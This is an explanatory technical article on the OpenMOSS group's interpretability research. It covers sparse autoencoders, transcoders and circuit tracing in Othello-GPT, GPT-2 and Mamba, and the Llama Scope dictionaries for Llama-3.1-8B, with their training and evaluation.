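# Llama Scope and the OpenMOSS interpretability program at Fudan University

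## The OpenMOSS group and the problem it set out to solve

Llama Scope is a set of 256 small neural networks that break the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, into parts that a person can interpret. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University in Shanghai released it in October 2024 as part of a longer program in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained neural networks. Developers write the code that trains a language model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior, and nobody knows in advance what any one of them does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse engineering a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

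Xipeng Qiu, a professor at Fudan's School of Computer Science, leads OpenMOSS. The group first became known for MOSS, a chatbot it put online in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) reported that the attention crashed the server. In *MOSS*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe a model with 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Human annotation was too expensive for a university to afford easily, so they trained the model on 1.1 million synthetic conversations. They also published the weights and the code. Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023) reported that Qiu argued for this openness at a forum in April 2023, where he hoped open models would save Chinese developers from duplicating work. *Llama Scope* (He,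 Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same reason for publishing its 256 networks, which other researchers could use without training their own.

Zhengfu He, one of the MOSS authors, runs OpenMOSS's interpretability work. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) credit their work to the "OpenMOSS Mech Interp project led by Zhengfu He" in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. The project's software library, *Language-Model-SAEs*, has a dated list of results, starting on 19 February 2024 with a study of a small model trained on the board game Othello.

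The group's papers from the first half of 2024 list only Fudan as an affiliation, and Llama Scope adds the Shanghai Innovation Institute. OpenMOSS now describes itself on its website as a research group under the institute that works closely with Fudan and a partner, MOSI Intelligence. But *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still lists the OpenMOSS Team within Fudan's School of Computer Science, so "Fudan group" remains a fair description.

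### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. The models that OpenMOSS studies are nearly all transformers, and its papers describe them in the terms that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, one block does the following:

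$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x)_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

(This description omits a rescaling step before each layer.) After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers added. A researcher can therefore split a later quantity into contributions from each earlier layer, at least where the steps in between are linear.

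Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and the layer's output is the sum of theirs. Up to constant factors, a single head computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The two formulas describe two separable parts of the head. The QK circuit, built from the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, scores every pair of positions, and softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights determine which earlier tokens position $i$ attends to. The OV circuit, built from the value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head copies from those tokens. With the weights $A_{ij}$ held fixed, the head is a linear function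 of its input. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, attends from the second "Harry" back to "Potter" (QK) and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token (OV).

The output of an MLP layer is harder to divide into contributions from earlier layers. An MLP layer processes each token position separately. One matrix maps the residual stream to a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as residual stream dimensions. A simple choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one earlier layer contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 2, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately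 gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of the work.

### Why neurons and heads are hard to read

The approach of understanding a neural network by interpreting its parts goes back to work on image models. Olah et al. (2020), in *Zoom in*, proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. As OpenMOSS uses the term, a feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents one concept, and its activation measures how strongly the concept is present. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections among them, that produces a given behavior.

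Researchers mostly can't find a language model's features by labeling its neurons one by one, because a single neuron often stands for more than one feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a tiny language model with one block and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. This one doesn't seem to be an exception. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which the neurons of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

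Attention heads are no easier to interpret. Some have a clear function, like the induction head above, but He, Wang and colleagues cite an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that failed for more than 90% of them. Even heads with a known function can have others. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help to form acronyms and copy earlier words.

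The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but when $n$ is large, far more can be nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional ones at overlapping angles. Overlap causes what they call interference, where one feature being active makes those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. But rare features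 are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models.

Superposition also isn't the only way to get a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. A polysemantic neuron alone is thus weak evidence for superposition,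 and anyone who relies on the hypothesis is assuming something about the model's geometry. According to He, Shu and colleagues, the hypothesis requires that activations break down into independent, interpretable features, that each feature be a direction whose magnitude gives its strength, that only a few features be active at once, and that there be more features than dimensions. They acknowledge published modifications and counterexamples but keep the hypothesis as a working framework.

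### Sparse autoencoders

Granted those assumptions, finding the features becomes a known mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning, and the standard tool for it in this field is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few features out of a large learned dictionary. It takes a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, copied from some point inside the language model, and has two parts:

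$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, produces $F$ numbers, one activation for each feature in the dictionary, and $F$ is usually several times larger than $D$. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. They label a feature after training, usually by collecting the passages on which it is most active.

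Faithful reconstruction alone would not produce readable features, since with more features than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector. The training objective has to favor explanations that use few of them. The quantity of interest is L0, the average number of features active per token, but a count jumps in whole steps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The early SAEs therefore penalized the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm:

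$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} |f_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) names two drawbacks. L1 is an imperfect stand-in for L0, and it pushes every activation toward zero, including those that ought to be large. That paper's alternative is the TopK rule, which keeps only the $K$ strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero:

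$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The loss no longer includes the penalty, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ until L0 reaches the desired value. Llama Scope uses a modified version of this method.

A small example shows how both forms work. Suppose the activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. All three have length one, and the third overlaps with the other two. The encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the input, with no offsets. For the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$. If the decoder used all three scores, it would output $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice the input, because the overlapping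 directions count the same content twice. TopK with $K=1$ keeps only the third feature, so the decoder outputs $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is exactly the input.

The first two features, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, would also rebuild it exactly. An L1 penalty also selects the third feature, because its activation of 2.0 is less than the other two features' total of 2.8. But unlike TopK, the L1 penalty shrinks the activation. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the third feature at strength $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + 0.2a$, which is lowest at $a = 1.9$, so the reconstruction is $(1.14, 1.52)$ instead of $(1.2, 1.6)$.

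Neither rule is guaranteed to recover the features the model stored. Suppose the first two features were present at strength 1 each, giving the input $(1,1)$. The scores are now 1, 1 and 1.4, and TopK with $K=1$ selects the third feature, which was absent. An L1 penalty also favors the wrong answer, because the third feature at 1.25 plus the first at 0.25 rebuilds $(1,1)$ with a total of 1.5, against 2 for the true answer. In thousands of dimensions, with features that rarely occur together, such mistakes should be much less common. Still, a low reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured number that would show whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory.

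Despite this, the approach spread. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes fitting sparse, readable stand-ins such as SAEs as the field's dominant remedy for unreadable activations. OpenMOSS has built SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and later applied the same idea to attention heads with Lorsa.

This work addresses two questions. The first is what the features are, including which concepts a model represents, at which layer, and whether a given dictionary has found the model's features or only something that fits its activations. The second is how the features cause one another. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), the project's first paper, addresses this second question. For example, an SAE trained on one layer might show that a feature for predicting "Potter" is active on the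 second "Harry". To explain why, a researcher has to find the earlier features, on that token and the ones before it, that activated it.

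## Tracing circuits through learned features, 2024: Othello-GPT, GPT-2 and Mamba

In early 2024, the standard way to find which parts of a language model produce a behavior was activation patching, which means copying internal activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones are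 important.

OpenMOSS's first interpretability paper aimed to find circuits without patching, partly because patching can push a model into states it never reaches on normal text. This problem depends partly on how researchers patch. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt, adding random noise to the key words and swapping them for similar words. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. In another task, noise made an attention head look harmful when earlier work had found it helpful, apparently by disrupting what the head attends to. They called this evidence tentative and recommended swapping words, which keeps the prompt realistic.

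Backup behavior is harder to avoid. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, where the right answer is the other name. "Name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When researchers disable them, other heads that don't normally copy the name start doing so. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling a whole attention layer likewise causes another to compensate. Removing a component can therefore make it seem unimportant even when it is essential in normal operation.

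The third problem was that measuring how $n$ earlier features affect a later one takes $n$ runs of the whole model, and a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features. A variant called direct patching uses less compute because it removes one feature and recomputes only the module under study. By He and colleagues' accounting, the compute it needs grows at the same rate as that of their method. They presented their method as an efficient alternative to patching but did not claim that it was overwhelmingly better.

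### Splitting one run into contributions

The alternative is to run the model once on an ordinary input and divide the activation of a chosen feature into contributions from earlier features. This requires writing the input to each layer as a sum of features. He and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on the output of every module that writes to the residual stream: the token embedding, each attention layer and each MLP layer. They decided against training them on the residual stream itself because separate dictionaries before and after a layer would describe its input and output in different terms, so subtracting one description from the other would not show what the layer added. Dictionaries on the MLP neurons would need 4 to 16 times as many parameters, and some of their features might have no effect on the layer's output.

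Attention is the easy case. Take a feature in the dictionary for an attention layer's output, and let $e$ be its row of encoder weights. Its activation on token $i$, before the ReLU, is

$$\tilde f_i = b + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i}\sum_{k} A^{h}_{ij}\, f_{k,j}\; e^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of earlier feature $k$ and $f_{k,j}$ is its activation on token $j$. Each term is the contribution of one feature on one token through one head's OV circuit. With the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ held fixed, the split is exact, apart from the dictionaries' reconstruction error and the rescaling step before each layer, where the group treats the scaling factor as a constant.

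The attention weights need their own explanation. The score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ depends on both tokens, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_{k,l} f_{k,i}\, f_{l,j}\; d_k^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_l$$

The method explains a single attention score, but not why one token gets more attention than another. The softmax applied to the scores makes each attention weight depend on all of them.

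MLP layers are harder because of their nonlinear function. The group's solution, Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC), applies to functions of the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, which include ReLU and its common smooth relatives. It computes the factor $\sigma$ from the full input and then treats it as a constant:

$$\mathrm{ADC}(f_k d_k) = e^{\top} W_{\mathrm{out}} \big[ (W_{\mathrm{in}}\, f_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x) \big]$$

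Here $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the MLP layer's two matrices and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For ReLU, $\sigma$ is 1 when a neuron's total input is positive and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, where one neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, $\sigma$ is 1, so ADC assigns them 3 and −1, which add up to the neuron's output of 2. If the total is negative, ADC assigns zero to both.

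### Othello-GPT

He and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model has 1.2 million parameters, 6 layers and a residual stream of width 128, and they trained it on about a billion sequences. Its only input is the list of moves so far, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board in terms of "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces" instead of black and white. Each dictionary had 1,024 features. Features in the early layers mostly represented the position of the current move, those in the middle layers the board state, and those in the last layer empty squares and legal moves. The dictionaries included every type of feature that earlier researchers had found by looking for it. But about 75% of the entries in each dictionary were dead features, which the group attributed to a sparsity penalty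 that was too low.

Their clearest circuit detects a flipped piece. In Othello, a player who places a piece flips any opposing pieces in a straight line between it and another of their pieces. To recognize a flip, the model has to combine information about at least three squares. In one game, a feature in the second MLP layer indicated that a piece had just changed to the current player's color. By ADC, its three largest contributors were features from the first attention layer, one for each of three consecutive moves along a line. Attention heads had also added information about which player owned each piece. The MLP layer then acted as an AND gate, marking the middle piece as flipped because the pieces on both sides belonged to the current player.

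Two heads jointly activated one of those three features, while the other two features got their input through a single head. The group interpreted the shared case as an instance of attention superposition, the hypothesis behind its later work on Lorsa. In another example from the same game, it found no significant sharing. One head retrieved information from the player's own earlier moves and another from the opponent's. The top three contributors in that example accounted for only a small part of the feature's activation. Most of the rest came from features with similar meanings, so even this small model's circuits contain a lot of redundancy.

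To check ADC, the group compared it with direct patching on 180 features, the three most active in each of the six MLP layers for each of ten random inputs. For each feature, the group used both methods to list the five most important earlier features. The average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four out of five. That is good agreement for an approximation that takes little compute, but direct patching is not ground truth, and both methods fail in at least one situation.

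In an OR gate, either of two features is enough to produce the output. A neuron can help implement one as $c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the neuron's input is −1 and $\sigma$ is 0, so ADC attributes $c$ to the constant 1 and gives $a$ and $b$ no credit. Patching also misses both features if it removes them one at a time, because removing either one alone leaves $c$ at 1. He and colleagues found a feature in the fifth MLP layer that ADC attributed mainly to constant offsets, and conjectured that an OR gate was responsible. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incomplete circuits in general to OR gates, and proposes combining the removal of components from a clean run with their restoration in a corrupted one. In the example, if $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, restoring either one raises $c$ from 0 to 1, so restoration finds both.

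### Transcoders and GPT-2

In May 2024 the group moved to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, and replaced ADC with transcoders, sparse networks that read an MLP layer's input and predict its output. Ge and colleagues presented this work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. A transcoder has the same structure and L1 penalty as an early sparse autoencoder and differs only in its training target, which is the MLP layer's output rather than the network's own input.

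A transcoder's ReLU does not cause the same problem as the ReLU in the MLP layer it replaces, because it acts on individual features rather than on neurons that each mix many features. When a transcoder feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, and the feature's activation equals the sum of its inputs. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature is the dot product of that feature's direction with the later feature's encoder weights, so it is the same for every input.

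Others had suggested the idea before without exploring it, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it at the same time in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and compared them with sparse autoencoders. Without knowing which features came from which network, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for the autoencoder. They also used the fixed connections to work out, from weights and activations but without seeing the text, that one GPT-2 feature responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations. They confirmed this when they read the text. Anthropic's later circuit tracing also builds on transcoders.

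Ge and colleagues describe the resulting computation as strictly linear, with no approximation, once the attention weights are fixed. That is true of the model after transcoders replace its MLP layers, but the transcoders themselves are approximations. They accounted for between 73% and 94% of the variation in the MLP layers' outputs, depending on the layer. The method records what the dictionaries miss as error terms and discards them before looking for a circuit, because nobody can interpret them.

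Later work raises a different doubt, about whether researchers need transcoders at all. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these features account for roughly half of all feature activations. The other features vary more from one training run to the next. Transcoders reconstructed layer outputs better and detected specific two-word phrases that neurons missed. But keeping only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did. The paper did not test OpenMOSS's GPT-2 transcoders, so its results don't refute any particular circuit below, but they weaken the case that neurons were the wrong units.

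### Hierarchical Attribution

Even a short prompt activates far too many features to inspect by hand. Ge and colleagues treat each active feature as a node in a graph and score its effect on a chosen output $t$ by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output:

$$\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

The usual approach computes every score in one backward pass and then deletes the nodes below a threshold. Some nodes therefore get credit for effects that pass through nodes that are later deleted. Hierarchical Attribution works backward from the output and deletes weak nodes as it reaches them, so no credit flows through them to earlier nodes. On 20 prompts of the two-name task, it recovered more of the output than the usual approach with the same number of nodes.

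A theorem then states that the output's activation equals the sum of the attribution scores of the leaves, the nodes with no inputs. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the output the remaining graph explains. Suppose two leaves with activations 2 and 1 feed one feature with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and this feature feeds the output with weight 2. The feature's activation is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, and the output is 1.4. The leaves' scores are $2 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2.0$ and $1 \times (-0.3) \times 2 = -0.6$, which also sum to 1.4. The proof replaces each active node with the weighted sum of its inputs, and each inactive node with zero, until only leaves remain.

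Because the sum requires no ablation, backup behavior can't distort it. But the published algorithm uses a positive threshold, so it deletes every node with a negative score, and the resulting circuit shows only what raised the output. In the example, it would delete the second leaf, and the remaining graph would sum to 2.0, more than the true output.

### Three circuits in GPT-2

Ge and colleagues traced a bracket circuit by computing direct contributions, which can be negative, to a feature in the second attention layer. This feature is active on text inside square brackets, and more so inside nested ones. On a test string with one pair of brackets inside another, an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP layer contributed 104.1% of the attention feature's activation inside the outer pair, 102.6% inside the inner pair, and 314.2% after the inner pair closed. These contributions exceed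 100% because others are negative, mainly that of a closing-bracket feature. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket contribution passed through one attention head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is.

To study induction, the group used a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice, split into the tokens "Web" and "M". On the second "Web", a feature raises the score of "M" as the next token. A single feature on the first "M" supplied 35.0% of that feature's activation and seven related ones another 33.0%, mostly through one induction head in the sixth layer. The head finds the right token through its QK circuit, which pairs a "Web" feature on the current token with a feature on the first "M" that means "the previous token was Web". An earlier head, which attends from each position to the token before it, writes this previous-token feature. Researchers already knew that induction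 takes two heads working in sequence, and the new analysis identifies the features that connect them.

The third circuit handles the two-name task, known as indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". It makes the same prediction if the first two names trade places, and earlier studies had treated the two prompts as one task. Ge and colleagues found the same heads at work in both, including the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, which keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. But the key features differ, which an analysis of heads alone would miss. When "Mary" comes second, a feature marks it as the name after "and", and the last token attends to a name in that position. When "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature that marks a likely main topic of the text. The paper calls the two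 sets of features completely different, which is too strong, since its appendix lists several that play the same role in both prompts.

Ge and colleagues state that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalize, which they call a trade-off between detail and universality. The two-name result compares only two prompts, so it shows that the same set of heads can perform different computations, but not how often the model uses each one.

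### Comparing a transformer with Mamba

In October 2024 the group asked whether features and circuits carry over to a different kind of model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token, and a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. The group trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

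$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\mathrm{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\mathrm{Mamba}}\big)$$

A correlation below 1 could come from the architecture or from chance in training the language model or the autoencoder. Two further comparisons, one with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed and one with new autoencoders for the same Pythia, help separate these causes. The averages changed somewhat between the preprint and the final version (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which used a different text dataset.

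| Pythia features compared with | Preprint, 2024 | Final version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 | 0.681 |
| Pythia with a different training seed | 0.76 | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia with new autoencoders | 0.81 | 0.806 |

Picking the best match from more than half a million candidates inflates the result, so Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's features against random autoencoders with the same sparsity. The average match for these had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. Individual neurons matched much less well than features, at 0.291. By this measure, changing the architecture lowers the match by only about 0.04 more than changing the training seed does. The bottom row matters as much for the rest of the program, because it shows that two sets of autoencoders for the same model don't learn exactly the same features.

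The averages also depend on which features the dictionaries contain. Pairs with correlations near 1 are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while more complex features usually score between 0.3 and 0.8 even when the paired features share a theme. Most features that score below about 0.2 are uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues add that autoencoders capture only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss might differ more between architectures.

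To find Mamba's induction circuit, the group returned to patching, this time restricting each change to chosen paths through the model. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and then "Harry" again, Mamba also predicts "Potter". Corrupting the state in layer 17 (counting from zero) lowered the score of the correct token by 8 to 10 points on average, depending on the distance between the two occurrences. Corrupting the state in any other layer did not lower it by much more than 2. Mamba and the transformer both combine the first "Harry" with "Potter", store the result and retrieve it when "Harry" appears again. The transformer uses a previous-token head and an induction head, while Mamba uses its convolution and its state. The group established this similarity by hand and did not measure it.

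In a transformer, the induction head reads the information directly from the position of "Potter", but in Mamba the information enters the state one token later. Corrupting the input to the state at "Potter" had almost no effect, while corrupting it at the following token lowered the correct score by 9 to 17 points. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" pattern and saw it again in early tests on the two-name task. They don't know why it occurs, since Mamba's design allows it to store the information immediately.

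## Llama Scope, October 2024: 256 sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B

Tracing a circuit requires a sparse autoencoder for every layer between the input and the output. The group could train its own set for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a full set takes far more compute to train. When He and colleagues released one in October 2024, they wrote that interpretability research was still somewhat disconnected from industrial-size models, and that thorough analyses often need autoencoders at several sites in the model.

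Llama Scope covers four sites in every layer: the attention layer's output, the MLP layer's output, the residual stream after the block, and the step from the MLP layer's input to its output, which uses a transcoder instead of an ordinary autoencoder. Each site in each layer has one dictionary of 32,768 features and another of 131,072, usually written as 32K and 128K. Across 32 layers, four sites and two widths, there are 256 networks with about 21 million features in total. Their weight matrices contain about 172 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has.

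With dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer, a researcher can calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a given feature's activation, as the group had done in Othello-GPT. A single dictionary can't show which attention layer moved the information from other tokens, or which features that layer used as input.

Google DeepMind had released a suite with similar coverage, Gemma Scope, two months earlier.

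| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| Layers | All | All |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, transcoder | The same, but with attention read before the output matrix $W_O$, and transcoders for the 2B model only |
| Features per dictionary | 32K and 128K | 16K to 1M, the widest at some layers only |
| Training text | SlimPajama, an open dataset | Google's own data |
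| Activation rule | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | JumpReLU |

He and colleagues published a similar table, which compares only the coverage of the two suites. Testing the suites directly against each other would be hard because they were built for different models.

### The training recipe

The training text came from SlimPajama, in pieces of 1,024 tokens. Using short pieces reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the dictionaries may work less well on longer texts. Activations from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the group usually mixes activations from many documents in a buffer before training on them.

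He and colleagues started from the TopK rule and changed it in three ways. Ordinary TopK ranks features by activation alone, although one with a long decoder direction can have a large effect on the reconstruction at a low activation. Llama Scope therefore ranks features by

$$f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. A feature with activation 3 and a direction of length 0.5 scores 1.5, and loses to one with activation 2 and length 1. The alternative is to force every direction to have length one throughout training. The evidence that the change helps is thin, since He and colleagues suspect a bug in the baseline they used to test it.

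The Llama Scope team also began training with a high K and lowered it gradually over the first 10% of steps. Under TopK, only the selected features receive a training signal. If K is 50 from the start, a feature that starts with a poor direction may never reach the top 50, and so never improve. Starting with a high K lets nearly all features improve before K falls.

After training, He and colleagues replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which compares each feature with a fixed threshold $\theta$:

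$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated. Suppose K is 2 and three features score 5, 4 and 3.9 on one token and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the next. TopK drops the feature that scores 3.9 on the first token but keeps the one that scores 0.1 on the second. A threshold of 1 keeps all three features on the first token and none on the second. A threshold also makes a feature's activation easier to explain, because whether the feature is active no longer depends on how strong the others are.

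### How well the dictionaries work

The new autoencoders used about 50 features per token (L0), down from about 150 for autoencoders with the older L1 penalty, and their reconstruction was as good or better.

To check that these features were interpretable, He and colleagues had GPT-4o score 768 features. Half came from the older kind of autoencoder, for comparison, so the sample covered only 384 of Llama Scope's 21 million features. On manual review, about 10% made no sense.

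They then tested the dictionaries outside their training conditions. On long texts, the reconstruction error was about 12% higher. They also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The loss rose by 0.162 for the base model, meaning the probability of the correct token fell by about 15% on average. For the instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, the loss rose by 0.090, a fall in probability of about 9%. He and colleagues caution against reading much into that gap. Each figure is an increase over a different model's own loss, so the gap doesn't show that the dictionaries fit the instruct model better. The result does suggest that the dictionaries remain usable on a model they weren't trained on.

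Wider dictionaries often split a broad feature into several narrow ones, but in at least one case the extra width also added a new feature. The 128K dictionary has a feature for Brexit with no counterpart in the 32K one. If a concept is missing from a Llama Scope dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Dead features in the attention dictionaries

Dead features, which almost never activate, were rarely an issue in training Llama Scope, according to He and colleagues. But Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later counted Llama Scope's dead features and found many in the dictionaries for attention outputs, at every layer, and in those for the last two MLP outputs. Their paper, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, was first released in August 2025 under another title.

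These are also the places where the activations occupy the fewest dimensions. To measure this, Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors per site and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which show how widely the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized values:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

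Four directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 4, but if one dominates, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the full width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the attention output's effect on the model's loss took only the top 39% of its directions, compared with 95% for the MLP output. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and traced much of it to the output matrix $W_O$, through which the heads write into overlapping directions. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries were trained on the activations before that matrix.

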